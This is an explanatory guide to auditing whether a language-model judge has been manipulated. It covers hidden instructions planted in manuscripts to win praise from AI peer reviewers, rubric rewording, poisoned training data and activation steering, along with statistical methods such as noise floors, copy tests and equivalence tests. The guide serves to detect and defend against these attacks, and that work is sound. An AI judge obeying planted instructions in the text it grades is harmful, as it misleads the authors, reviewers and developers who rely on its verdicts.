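# How to measure whether a language-model judge has been manipulated

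## What a language-model judge returns and how an intervention can change it

A language-model judge is a large language model that scores, compares or ranks outputs, most often those of other models. This practice, called "LLM-as-a-judge", spread because human assessors are slow and expensive. A judge's verdicts can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of what it reads, such as when someone plants an instruction in the text, rewrites the scoring guide, retrains the model or replaces it with a newer one. Any such change to the judge, its instructions or its input is an intervention. To measure its effect, an auditor compares the new scores with baseline scores, which the judge gives to the same items without the intervention.

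### The forms a verdict can take

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, represents the judge as a function, R = P(X, C), where X is the set of items to judge, C is the context (instructions, criteria, examples and the prompt template) and R is the verdict. If X has one item, the judgement is pointwise, and the judge gives a score, say from 1 to 10, or a label such as pass or fail. If X has two items, the judgement is pairwise, and the judge picks the better one or declares a tie. If X has more than two, the judgement is listwise, and the judge ranks them.

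These forms carry different information. Scores for eight answers imply a ranking of the eight, apart from ties, and an outcome for each of the 28 possible pairs. A ranking does not show how good the answers are or how far apart they are in quality, so it will not change if the judge becomes equally more generous to every answer.

A reward model is closely related to a prompted judge. Developers train it on people's preferences between answers to give each question-and-answer pair a single numerical score. *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out that a reward model usually gives no written explanation, but that sorting its scores produces choices and rankings.

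A prompted judge produces text, and software called a parser then extracts the verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) therefore treats the judge as a measurement pipeline in which the prompt, the parser and the fallback rule for unreadable replies all affect the reported score. In the paper's experiment with debating judges, the program recorded a vote for answer A whenever the parser could not read a first-round verdict. The program had not stored the raw replies, so nobody could tell afterwards how many votes for A the models had actually cast.

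### Where people use judges

Benchmark builders use judges to mark open-ended answers that no answer key covers. Search companies use them to label results for relevance. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Bing has done so since late 2022, alongside expert human labellers. Developers use judges to grade outputs for safety, where one wrong pass can let a harmful answer through. In training, the judge's score can serve as the reward, so the model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that a judge's biases spread this way, unnoticed, into the models it is supposed to check.

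Peer review is the most contested use. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers had used AI tools while reviewing, often against the rules. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that 21% of the reviews at one AI conference in 2025 were probably AI-generated. Some organisers now use AI reviewers openly. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gives every submission to its conference an AI review without a score, according to *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025). Score statistics can't be used to detect manipulation of those reviews.

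### Where an intervention can enter

The judged text is the input most exposed to manipulation, because its author controls it and may badly want a high score. The alteration can be an instruction to the judge or just a cue. Xu and colleagues tested cues by adding notes about who had written an answer or how many earlier reviewers had liked it, without changing the answer itself.

An intervention can also change the prompt, particularly the rubric, which is the written criteria the judge is supposed to apply. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026), rewording the rubric was enough to shift a judge's preferences on one body of data. The judge's behaviour on the validation benchmark still looked stable, so an auditor who checked only the benchmark would have approved the new rubric.

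The other entry points are in the model. Someone can tamper with the judge's training data, as in the *BadJudge* (2025) experiments, or change its weights directly through further training. Someone can also leave the weights alone and add a vector to the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it reads. Xu and colleagues did this too. An operator can also replace the judge with a newer version, often without thinking of that as an intervention.

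A hidden instruction in one manuscript affects only that manuscript's evaluation, whereas a new rubric or new weights affect everything the judge evaluates. Scores alone don't show where the intervention was made, because a softer rubric and retraining can produce the same general rise of one point.

### A documented case: hidden instructions to AI reviewers

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had put instructions to AI reviewers, hidden from human readers, in manuscripts on arXiv, a public repository of research papers. The instructions asked for praise or acceptance. Lin found 18 such manuscripts in the repository. That number is a lower bound, since authors could have included the text for the review and removed it before making the paper public. Lin found no examples in peer-reviewed publications at the time, but there were some by November 2026, according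 to the headline of Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026).

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, measured how such instructions change the scores. They had five models rate 100 submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model rated each paper three times in its original state and three times with an instruction added. The researchers tried four wordings, all taken from real manuscripts. The table gives the mean rating without an instruction, with the wording that produced the lowest mean, and with the wording that produced the highest.

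| Judge | No instruction | Lowest of four wordings | Highest of four wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.06 | 7.73 | 9.86 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.03 | 6.92 | 8.94 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 5.78 | 6.97 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 6.96 | 9.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.38 | 7.17 | 7.84 |

The largest rises were 2.80 points for DeepSeek, 1.91 for Gemini and 1.24 for GPT-5. Two of the four wordings changed Gemini's mean by no more than about a tenth of a point, and the wording that changed DeepSeek's score most changed GPT-5's by only 0.20. Finding little or no effect for one judge and one wording is therefore weak evidence about any other pair. The result also depends on the software around the judge. These judges received text extracted from the PDF, and Zhou and colleagues note that a system which reads page images would never receive the hidden words.

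The experimenters put the instruction into all 100 papers, so the mean score of the whole set rose. A real conference has a few such papers among thousands. If one paper in 100 gains 2.80 points, the mean rises by only 0.028, which nobody would notice, but that paper may now rank above most of its competitors.

### Four kinds of change

A score shift is a change in the level or the spread of the scores. The rises in the table are changes of level.

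An order change is a change in which items score above which others. In a 2024 search-evaluation campaign described by Balog and colleagues, a purpose-built submission ranked 5th under automatic judging and 28th under human assessment. This example compares a judge with people rather than a judge before and after an intervention, but it gives an idea of how far a single entry's rank can move.

Loss of discrimination means the judge still returns usable scores, but the scores no longer separate good items from bad. The judge can still appear to work normally. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that after one version change, the new judge gave 93% of research proposals the same score while still writing a different, specific justification for each.

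Unusable output is the crudest of the four changes. The judge refuses, rambles, or answers in a form that the parser cannot extract a verdict from. The validity rate is the share of calls that return a usable verdict, and a high rate does not show that the verdicts are right.

Zhang and Yang offer a small model that shows why the first three can occur separately. They write the score of an item x as

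s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

where z(x) is a list of the judge's assessments of x on separate criteria (soundness and novelty, for instance), w holds the weight of each criterion, b is a constant, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into a score. If only b changes, every item moves by the same amount before g converts the total, and the order survives. If the balance of the weights in w changes, some pairs of items trade places, and no conversion table from old scores to new can put them back, because two items with the same old score may now have different new ones. If g becomes flat over the range where the items lie, they all come out with nearly the same score, whatever the judge noticed about them. Zhang and Yang had changes of version in mind, but the algebra also suits other interventions that act on all items alike, such as a new rubric. Unusable output falls outside the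 model, since there is then no s(x) to explain.

Real interventions often produce several of these changes together. In *SafeReview* (2026), hidden prompts raised the mean rating from 5.72 to 7.33 and sharply reduced the spread of the ratings. Because the scale has a maximum, a higher mean is likely to come with a smaller spread. When the mean is 9.86 out of 10, as it was for DeepSeek, the papers' ratings can differ very little.

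### Why one number is not enough

Every summary statistic discards some information. The mean does not depend on which item received which score, so it stays the same if two items swap scores. A rank correlation uses only the order of the items, so it is unchanged by a rise that all of them share. Both are calculated from the scores the judge returned, so they miss failed calls unless those are counted separately. When Xu and colleagues altered a judge's activations, they therefore separately tracked the size of the shift, how well the ranking was preserved, and the validity of the output.

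Zhou and colleagues tested a defence in which they told DeepSeek to look for planted instructions before scoring. The attack had raised its mean score to 10.00. With the defence, the mean fell to 7.27, which was not significantly different from the 7.06 for the untouched papers in a t-test. But 25 of the 100 papers still scored more than 1.5 points above their original scores, and 17 scored more than 1.5 points below. These rises and falls largely cancelled out in the mean, though some of them may be ordinary variation between two scorings of the same paper.

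### Change and intent

None of these statistics can establish why a score changed or whether anyone intended to manipulate it. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) reworded paper abstracts without changing the science, and ratings on a 10-point scale rose by 1.31 points with one AI reviewer and 0.88 with another. Gal adds that such rewording is hard to tell from ordinary editing. An author who polishes an abstract in good faith could produce the same rise.

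Even a hidden instruction in a paper does not prove that its authors tried to manipulate a language-model judge. The organisers of ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, hid instructions in submissions to catch reviewers who used a language model against the rules. In ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), they state that they are not judging the reviewers' intentions. NeurIPS, a third such conference, did something similar, and The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) describes a reviewer who rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. He withdrew the objection after he found hidden prompts in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing them.

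Some of the 2025 manuscripts' authors claimed to have set traps of their own. Lin rejects this, arguing that a neutral trap would not need to ask for a favourable review. I find that argument persuasive, but it rests on the wording of the instructions, not on the scores. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) covers a case in which Taylor & Francis retracted a paper after its authors confirmed that they had inserted the instructions. Whether a change in the verdicts does harm is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the verdicts are used for.

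### The eight-answer example

An invented example shows how the statistics differ. A judge scores eight answers, A to H, on a scale of 1 to 10. Its baseline scores run from 2 for A to 9 for H. Five interventions then act on the judge, each starting from the baseline.

| Answer | Baseline | Uniform rise | One answer raised | Two exchanged | Scores bunched | Scores missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
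| A | 2 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 6 | none |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | none |
| C | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | none |
| D | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| E | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| F | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| G | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| H | 9 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 9 |

The uniform rise is a pure score shift because every answer gains a point and keeps its rank. H is now at 10, the top of the scale, so a second rise would leave G and H tied.

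In the second case, A's score changes enough to move A from last place to first, while the other seven scores stay the same. This is the pattern to expect when only one author has planted an instruction.

When A and H swap scores, the judge still returns the same eight numbers, so the order of the answers changes but the overall distribution does not. When scores bunch, H stays on top and no answer overtakes another, but the other seven all get the same score.

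In the last case, the five scores the judge returned are unchanged. The three missing scores are the lowest, so averaging only the returned scores makes the answers seem to have improved.

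## Setting up the comparison so that a change can be attributed to the intervention

In the eight-answer example, only the intervention can have changed a score, because the baseline column is exact. Real judges often score the same answer differently on a second run, and the company hosting the model may alter the service between runs. An auditor has to plan the runs so that these other causes either affect both sides of the comparison equally or are measured separately.

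### Freezing the judge and pairing the items

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a combination of six parts: the model's weights, the chat template, the rubric, the decoding settings, the parser and the serving software. Changing any part creates a new judge under this definition. The auditor should fix and record all six before the first call, choose the items before seeing any output, and store every raw reply.

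It is hard to keep a hosted model unchanged during an experiment. For *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), Yorke used a dated version of GPT-4.1 and completed all 17 runs of the main experiment in one day. Yorke had run an earlier part of the study in May and August under an undated model name, so the differences between those runs may include changes to the model. A provider can also change the serving software without changing the version name, as Ayyagari points out in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026). The best protection is to send the baseline and altered calls in the same period, in shuffled order. If all the baseline calls go out on Monday and all the altered ones on Friday, a change in the service on Wednesday will look like an effect of the intervention.

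The auditor scores every item with and without the intervention and analyzes the difference for each item. Scores usually vary far more between items than an intervention changes any one of them, and pairing removes this variation. If the auditor lost track of which raised score belonged to which baseline score in the example's uniform-rise column, the two means would still differ by 1. But the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 2.45, so an unpaired t-test gives t = 0.82, which is far from significant. With the pairs intact, all eight differences equal 1.

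The same design works for a single suspect document. The auditor scores it several times as submitted and several times without the suspicious passage.

### Why a judge disagrees with itself

The noise floor is the change between two runs of the unaltered judge on the same items. Some of this change can come from deliberate randomness. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks something other than the most likely token. At temperature zero it should always pick the most likely one, so many people expect identical replies.

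Hosted models often give different outputs for the same input, even at temperature zero. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 differs very slightly from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A server that batches many users' requests may add the same numbers in a different order from one moment to the next. Some models also send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, and the other requests in the batch can affect which ones. Differences between machines may add to this. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny discrepancy can change which one the judge picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ. Ayyagari offers these as likely causes but could not isolate them from outside the service. Yorke cites earlier work by Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, who found no variation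 at temperature zero when they ran open-weight judges locally.

Ayyagari had four judges compare the answers of ten models with a fixed reference answer on two public sets of prompts, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature zero. The table gives the chance that two runs of the same comparison returned different verdicts.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
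| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | run not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The disagreement is concentrated in a minority of items. Gemini's verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of its Arena-Hard comparisons, and within that group two runs gave different verdicts about 40% of the time. Its overall ranking of the models hardly changed.

Yorke found a much higher rate. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts from a newer version of Arena-Hard, judging each pair in both orders. On an unchanged rerun, the result (win, loss or tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts, while the overall score moved by about one point in 100. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled. Yorke had chosen two closely matched models, so many comparisons were close,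 and each result combined two verdicts. The required form of reply probably mattered too, because only 2.0% to 7.0% of results changed on a rerun when GPT-4.1 had to return a verdict without reasoning.

A noise floor applies only to the judge, prompt, set of items and statistic for which it was measured. An auditor can't take it from a published table, or use the mean score's noise floor to assess changes in individual verdicts.

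Two runs are the minimum. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recommend at least three, and Ayyagari recommends at least five. Even five runs reveal little about a single item. If an answer wins none of five comparisons, its true chance of winning could still be as high as about 45%. Both studies also advise turning off caching, in which the provider returns a stored reply to a repeated request. Cached replies make a judge look more consistent than it is. Ayyagari did not control for caching, so the rates in the table are lower bounds, and caching may partly explain Haiku's very low figure.

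### Subtracting the noise floor

If 27% of verdicts change under an intervention and 21% change anyway, the obvious step is to subtract. But the altered judge has its own noise floor, which may be quite different, so the auditor needs to run the altered judge at least twice as well. Yorke's measure allows for both:

excess = D(baseline, altered) − ½ [D(baseline, baseline) + D(altered, altered)]

When the instructions asked for a bare verdict, 41.6% of results differed from the baseline. Two runs of the same setup also disagreed with each other, on 21.2% of items for one setup and 5.6% for the other, an average of 13.4%. Subtracting that average leaves an excess of 28.2 percentage points. For instructions that put accuracy first, the excess was only 6.7 points.

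The average is the right amount to subtract because it makes the expected excess zero when the baseline and altered judges have the same verdict probabilities, and positive otherwise. If the baseline judge returns each verdict v on an item with probability p(v), the altered judge returns it with probability q(v), and the runs are independent, the expected excess is ½ Σ (p(v) − q(v))². Suppose the baseline judge prefers answer A in 60% of runs and the altered judge prefers it every time. Baseline and altered runs disagree 40% of the time, but two baseline runs disagree 48% of the time. Subtracting only the baseline's noise would give −8 points, so an auditor could miss an instruction that makes an inconsistent judge always choose the same answer. Yorke's formula gives 40 − ½(48 + 0) = 16 points.

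### Adding a neutral intervention

The auditor needs a neutral control to tell whether the content of an intervention mattered or whether any change of that kind would have had the same effect. Repeated runs can't show this. For a planted thirty-word instruction, the control is another thirty words with no bearing on the score, in the same place and format and ideally also addressed to the reader. For a new rubric, it is a rewording with the same meaning. For retrained weights, it is the same amount of training on unrelated data, and for a vector added to the activations, it is a vector of the same size in a random direction. The difference between the intervention and the control estimates the effect of the content, while the difference between the control and the baseline shows how sensitive the judge is to any change of that kind. Several controls are better than one, because any single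 "neutral" text may have an effect of its own.

One of Yorke's changes comes close to this design. It added a statement that the task was coding assistance. This was true of about half the prompts and false of the others, which were mathematics problems. On the coding prompts, the excess was 2.2 points (95% interval −0.4 to 5.0), so the added text may have had no effect there. On the mathematics prompts, it was 5.5 points (2.5 to 8.8). The intervals overlap, so this only weakly suggests that the false content mattered more than the presence of extra words.

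Usami and colleagues used a tighter control to test whether showing a judge a third computer program, which could not win, would disturb its comparison of two others. Showing a third program requires an extra instruction to compare only the first two, so they put that instruction in both versions of the prompt, and only the third program differed. With the third program included, one judge correctly called ties between equivalent programs 86% of the time, down from 100%, though the judge became slightly better at spotting faulty programs. The test used only 32 tasks, and the researchers call it exploratory.

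### Comparing an answer with an exact copy of itself

In a pairwise comparison, the auditor can give the judge the same answer twice. The only correct verdict is a tie, so the auditor can count any preference as an error without deciding which answer is better. Usami and colleagues call such a preference "dark current", after the signal a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

They took 102 answers from RewardBench 2, a public collection of prompts with preferred and rejected answers, and tested two judges with two rubrics each. None of the four combinations produced any preference in 102 copies. Two further judges gave the same result in three of their four combinations. In the fourth, gpt-oss-120b preferred one copy twice. That observed rate is below the researchers' 5% limit, but they didn't certify the combination because the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate is 6.0%. For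 the combinations with no preferences, the upper bound is 2.9%.

Blank answers need to be analyzed separately from text. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical text, but it picked a winner in all 40 pairs of empty answers and all 40 pairs made only of spaces. Pooling the three groups gives an error rate of 67%, although the rate was 0% for text and 100% for blanks.

Repeated runs can miss the errors that copies reveal. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict on every run. Norman and colleagues measured the test-retest reliability of 16 judges at temperature zero and found means of 0.943 on one benchmark and 0.911 on a harder one, where 1 is perfect agreement. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992, but it also had the largest position bias of all 21 judges in the study, choosing the first answer at a rate 19 points away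 from 50%.

For this reason, the auditor should also show each ordinary pair in both orders. Usami and colleagues tested two judges this way on 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. Llama-3.1-8B picked the same position both times in 58 pairs. Qwen2.5-14B picked the same position in 32 pairs and the same answer in 27. Counting preferences alone would have made the two judges look almost identical.

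The copy test also works for planted text. The auditor adds the suspect instruction to one of two identical answers and a neutral passage of the same length to the other, then alternates which copy comes first. Answer quality can't explain a preference for the copy with the instruction.

However, a judge that calls everything a tie would also pass the copy test. With the stricter of the two rubrics, Qwen2.5-32B passed the copy test every time but chose the benchmark's preferred answer in only 58.8% of ordinary comparisons.

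### The Judge Reliability Harness

Writing neutral variants by hand is slow. The Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source tool from the research organisation RAND, uses language models to generate them and lets people review the results. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), Dev, Sloan and colleagues used it to test four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Two of the benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench, mainly call for yes-or-no verdicts on safety. In a third, Persuade, judges score school essays from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the verdict matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges.

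| What the tool did to the text | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Changed the spacing or indentation, three ways | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrased it | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Made it longer | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Made it shorter | 72.5% | not reported | 47.5% |
| Reversed the correct verdict | 50.0% | 63.3% | not run |

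Dev and colleagues conclude that changing the layout disturbs judges more than rewording does. This calls for caution because, as the first row shows, judges matched the expected grade on Persuade only 37.5% of the time when nothing had changed. The low figures for layout on that benchmark are therefore no evidence that layout was to blame. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing disturbed judges more than layout did. The HarmBench results fit the claim, but the researchers drew only ten source items from each of these three benchmarks. On Persuade, where each of these tests used ten samples, a single verdict changes a judge's result by ten percentage points.

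The figures also compare each verdict with an expected label rather than with the judge's own earlier verdict, so mistakes the judge would have made anyway lower the figures in every row. An auditor using the tool to look for the effect of an intervention should compare the judge with its own baseline. The last row serves as a positive control. The verdict ought to change there, and if it never does, something is wrong with the judge or the setup.

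Machine-written variants need checking. In a fourth benchmark, made of logs of AI agents' actions, reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 logs that the tool edited to introduce rule violations.

### Putting an interval round the change

The paired bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on which items were sampled. The auditor draws n items at random with replacement from the original n, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each item keeps its scores from every run and condition. The auditor computes the statistic on this new sample, then repeats the process many times (Yorke used 20,000 resamples). The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

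Two columns of the eight-answer example have the same mean change of one point but different intervals. When every answer rises by one point, every resample has a mean change of 1. When only answer A rises, by 8 points, the mean change depends on how often A is drawn, and the 34% of resamples that omit A show no change. The 95% interval then runs from 0 to 3, so the average gives no firm evidence of a general shift, although A has plainly changed. To find out whether one item has changed, the auditor has to rerun that item.

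The zero-width interval for the uniform rise doesn't prove certainty either. Usami and colleagues got a zero-width interval when one of their judges made no errors in a test, and they warned that it reflected only the tasks they had observed.

When computing the interval, the auditor should draw related results together. If the set contains five answers to each question, those answers probably react alike, so the auditor should draw whole questions. Repeated runs of the same item should also stay together, as should the two orders of a pair. Treating each call to the judge as a separate item makes the interval too narrow.

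Running the judge more times can't make up for testing it on too few items. Ayyagari checked which neighbours in a ranking of ten models were too close to separate. With Gemini as the judge on Arena-Hard, six of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close. The count stayed at six when Ayyagari removed the judge's run-to-run noise from the calculation, so the limited number of prompts was enough to make those pairs inseparable.

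### Correcting for many comparisons

The hidden-instruction experiment by Zhou and colleagues used five judges and four wordings, for a total of 20 comparisons. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Holm's method keeps that chance at or below 5%. The auditor sorts the m p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Usami and colleagues used this method for their copy tests. If a judge's true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in 102 copies would be 0.95¹⁰², or 0.0053. With four tests in the group, the corrected p-value is 0.021, still below 0.05. The auditor has to decide which tests belong to the group before looking at the results, because it is easy to drop tests from the group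 afterwards.

### Showing that nothing important changed

A non-significant difference does not show that the judge is unchanged. Suppose the judge's scores on 50 items rise by 0.1 points on average, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. The 95% interval for the mean rise runs from about −0.3 to 0.5, so the difference is not significant, but the true rise could still be half a point. An auditor who tests very few items could miss the effect of almost any intervention.

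An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the scores changed by enough to matter, and the auditor needs evidence to reject it. The auditor chooses a margin, the largest change that would not matter in practice, and runs two one-sided tests. One is used to rule out a fall at least as large as the margin, and the other a rise of that size. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the auditor can call the scores equivalent within the margin. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies wholly inside the margin.

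Suppose the margin is 0.2, the standard deviation is 1.5 and there are 441 items. An observed rise of 0.05 gives a 90% interval from −0.07 to 0.17, which lies inside the margin, so the judge passes. An observed rise of 0.10 gives an interval from −0.02 to 0.22, which includes zero but extends past the margin. That result shows neither a significant change nor equivalence, and the auditor should report it as inconclusive. In a very large sample, a change can be statistically significant and still lie inside the margin.

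An earlier version of a paper by Usami and colleagues claimed that a stricter prompt made a judge more cautious without reducing its ability to tell answers apart. They have withdrawn that claim and now state that calling a result "unchanged" requires an equivalence test with a contrast chosen in advance.

A finding of equivalence also applies only to the statistic that the auditor tested. Yorke's accuracy-first instructions changed the overall score by −0.49 points, with a 95% interval from −1.90 to 0.95, so the two sets of instructions would count as equivalent with a margin of two points. But 26.9% of individual results differed between the two sets, more than reruns alone would explain.

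### How many items to score

The approximate number of items needed to detect a mean shift is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and d is the smallest shift worth detecting. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size d if there is one. For a shift of 0.2 points and a standard deviation of 1.5, this gives (2.8 × 1.5 / 0.2)² = 21² = 441 items. Halving the shift to 0.1 quadruples the number to 1,764, while a shift of half a point takes only 71.

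The standard deviation of the differences has to come from a small pilot with the same judge and the same kind of item. Pairing keeps it smaller. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the differences have one of 1.5, the correlation between an item's two scores is about 0.72. Without pairing, the auditor would need 1,568 items in each group.

Other choices raise the number of items needed. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 needs about 482 items for 80% power, even if the true change is zero. Testing at 0.0025, the strictest threshold for 20 comparisons under Holm's method, requires about 840. If each question has five answers whose differences have a correlation of 0.5, the auditor needs three times the 441 answers the formula gives, or 1,323.

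Averaging several runs of each item reduces only the variance that comes from rerunning. Suppose rerunning accounts for 1.0 of the 2.25 variance in the example. Five runs per condition would cut the variance to 1.45 and the number of items needed from 441 to 285. But each item would then take ten calls, for a total of 2,850, while scoring 441 items once per condition takes only 882. When items are plentiful, it takes fewer calls to add items and rerun only enough of them to measure the noise floor.

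In the copy test, the auditor needs 59 identical pairs without a single preference to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% requires 299 such pairs.

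## Checking that the judge still returns usable verdicts

In the last column of the eight-answer example, the judge returned no score for A, B or C. The validity rate, the share of calls that return a usable verdict, fell from 8/8 to 5/8 (62.5%). An auditor should check this rate first, because every mean, correlation and count of changed verdicts uses only the calls that produced a verdict. An intervention that changes which calls succeed can change all of those statistics without changing any score.

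The share of usable verdicts is calculated from the number of verdicts the auditor requested, not the number of replies received. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for testing judges, includes prompts that ask for five verdicts in one reply, so a reply with only four scores four out of five. The benchmark reports compliance with the required layout separately because a reply can break the layout and still contain a clear verdict.

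When a judge returns verdicts in batches, a missing verdict can also shift every later one in the batch onto the wrong item. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested how 25 judges react to reworded instructions. They also ran one judge through software that sent it items in batches of fifty, and one batch came back eight verdicts short. To avoid mismatched verdicts, they rejected the whole batch and sent it again.

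### How a verdict goes missing

The table gives invented examples of what can go wrong when a judge should return a score from 1 to 10. JSON is a standard text format for structured data.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't assess this content." |
| Words instead of a number | "A strong answer, well above average." |
| Out-of-range value | "12" |
| Interval | "7–8" |
| Truncation | A long analysis that reaches the length limit before the score |
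| Malformed structure | A JSON record with no closing bracket |
| Parser error | "Score: 7/10", which the parser reads as 10 |

Truncated replies and refusals are worth counting separately because a longer limit may fix truncation but won't fix refusals. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that a program that counts refusals as parsing failures will report a formatting problem that doesn't exist. In a pilot by Ayyagari, the parser failed on about 24% of one judge's replies and almost none of another's. The cause was a bug in how the replies were generated, not a natural tendency of the judge to write long replies.

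Some failures are purely formatting errors. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes a test of four reply formats, in which one model left out closing brackets and put stray spaces in JSON field names. The researchers used only 15 inoffensive items so that the judges would have no reason to refuse. The test therefore did not measure how often a judge would refuse harmful material.

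A parser that checks only syntax would accept well-formed JSON that contains no verdict. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), some judges of code comments returned empty JSON of this kind, and how often they did so depended on the model, the language and the prompt style. The parser therefore also has to check that the verdict is present and has a permitted value.

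The validity rate depends on the parser's strictness as well as the judge. Usami and colleagues made 612 calls to the model Devstral Small 2 and got a complete reply every time. But 211 of the replies put the JSON inside Markdown code fences, which mark text to be displayed as code, and the parser accepted only bare JSON, so the validity rate was 65.5%. A more forgiving parser could have stripped the fences. The researchers had decided in advance to require bare JSON, allow no retries and accept at most 1% invalid replies, so they reported no results on the judge's quality. Either kind of parser is defensible if the auditor chooses it beforehand and uses it on both sides of the comparison.

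### Repairs that hide failures

Many programs query the judge again when they can't read its reply, so the final validity rate can stay high even when many attempts fail. Suppose a program allows two retries, attempts fail independently, and an intervention raises the failure rate per attempt from 2% to 20%. Only 0.2³ = 0.8% of items would then end up without a verdict, so the final validity rate would fall only from almost 100% to 99.2%.

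Retries can also change the verdicts. If a judge passes a particular answer on half its attempts and refuses to assess it on the other half, allowing two retries will produce a recorded pass 87.5% of the time. The auditor should store every attempt and report the validity rate for first attempts alongside the rate after retries.

Constrained decoding prevents most format failures. As the judge generates its output, the software blocks any token that would break the required format, so the judge can only return a permitted verdict. When Ayyagari switched to constrained decoding, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge and benchmark. But a judge that would otherwise have output a refusal or a request for more information now returns a verdict that looks like any other.

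*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) examined the practice of reading a judge's verdict from its first token, without letting it write a reply. That token was a verdict for between 50.6% and 100% of pairs, depending on the conditions. Changing two characters in the answer format moved the figure by 17 percentage points. Even when the first token looked like a verdict, it differed from the judge's eventual conclusion in up to 5.5% of cases. When a judge doesn't always begin with a verdict, forcing one from the first token measures something different from parsing one from a free reply.

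Researchers disagree about whether to constrain the judge's output. Ayyagari recommends it as standard practice, because parsing failures otherwise get mixed up with real variation in the verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) decided against it in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* because they wanted to test judges as existing safety benchmarks use them, and because support for constraints varies between providers. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, accepted the setting for JSON output and then returned ordinary prose without any warning. For an audit, the best choice is usually to use the deployed system's output setting and add a sample of unconstrained calls to measure how often the constraint hides a refusal.

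Default values do the most damage because they make a failure look like a real verdict. The debate program described earlier did this by recording a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a reply. If a program gave A, B and C in the eight-answer example a default score of 5, the validity rate would appear to be 100% and the mean would be 6.25.

A parser can also record a verdict for a reply that doesn't contain one. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, uses a parser that tries six rules in turn to decide whether a judge called a solution correct or incorrect. The final rule takes whichever of those two words appears last in the reply, so it would count "I would need the diagram to tell which steps are correct" as CORRECT. The researchers label this rule low-confidence, and an auditor should report how many verdicts depend on such a rule.

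### A parser that turned INCORRECT into CORRECT

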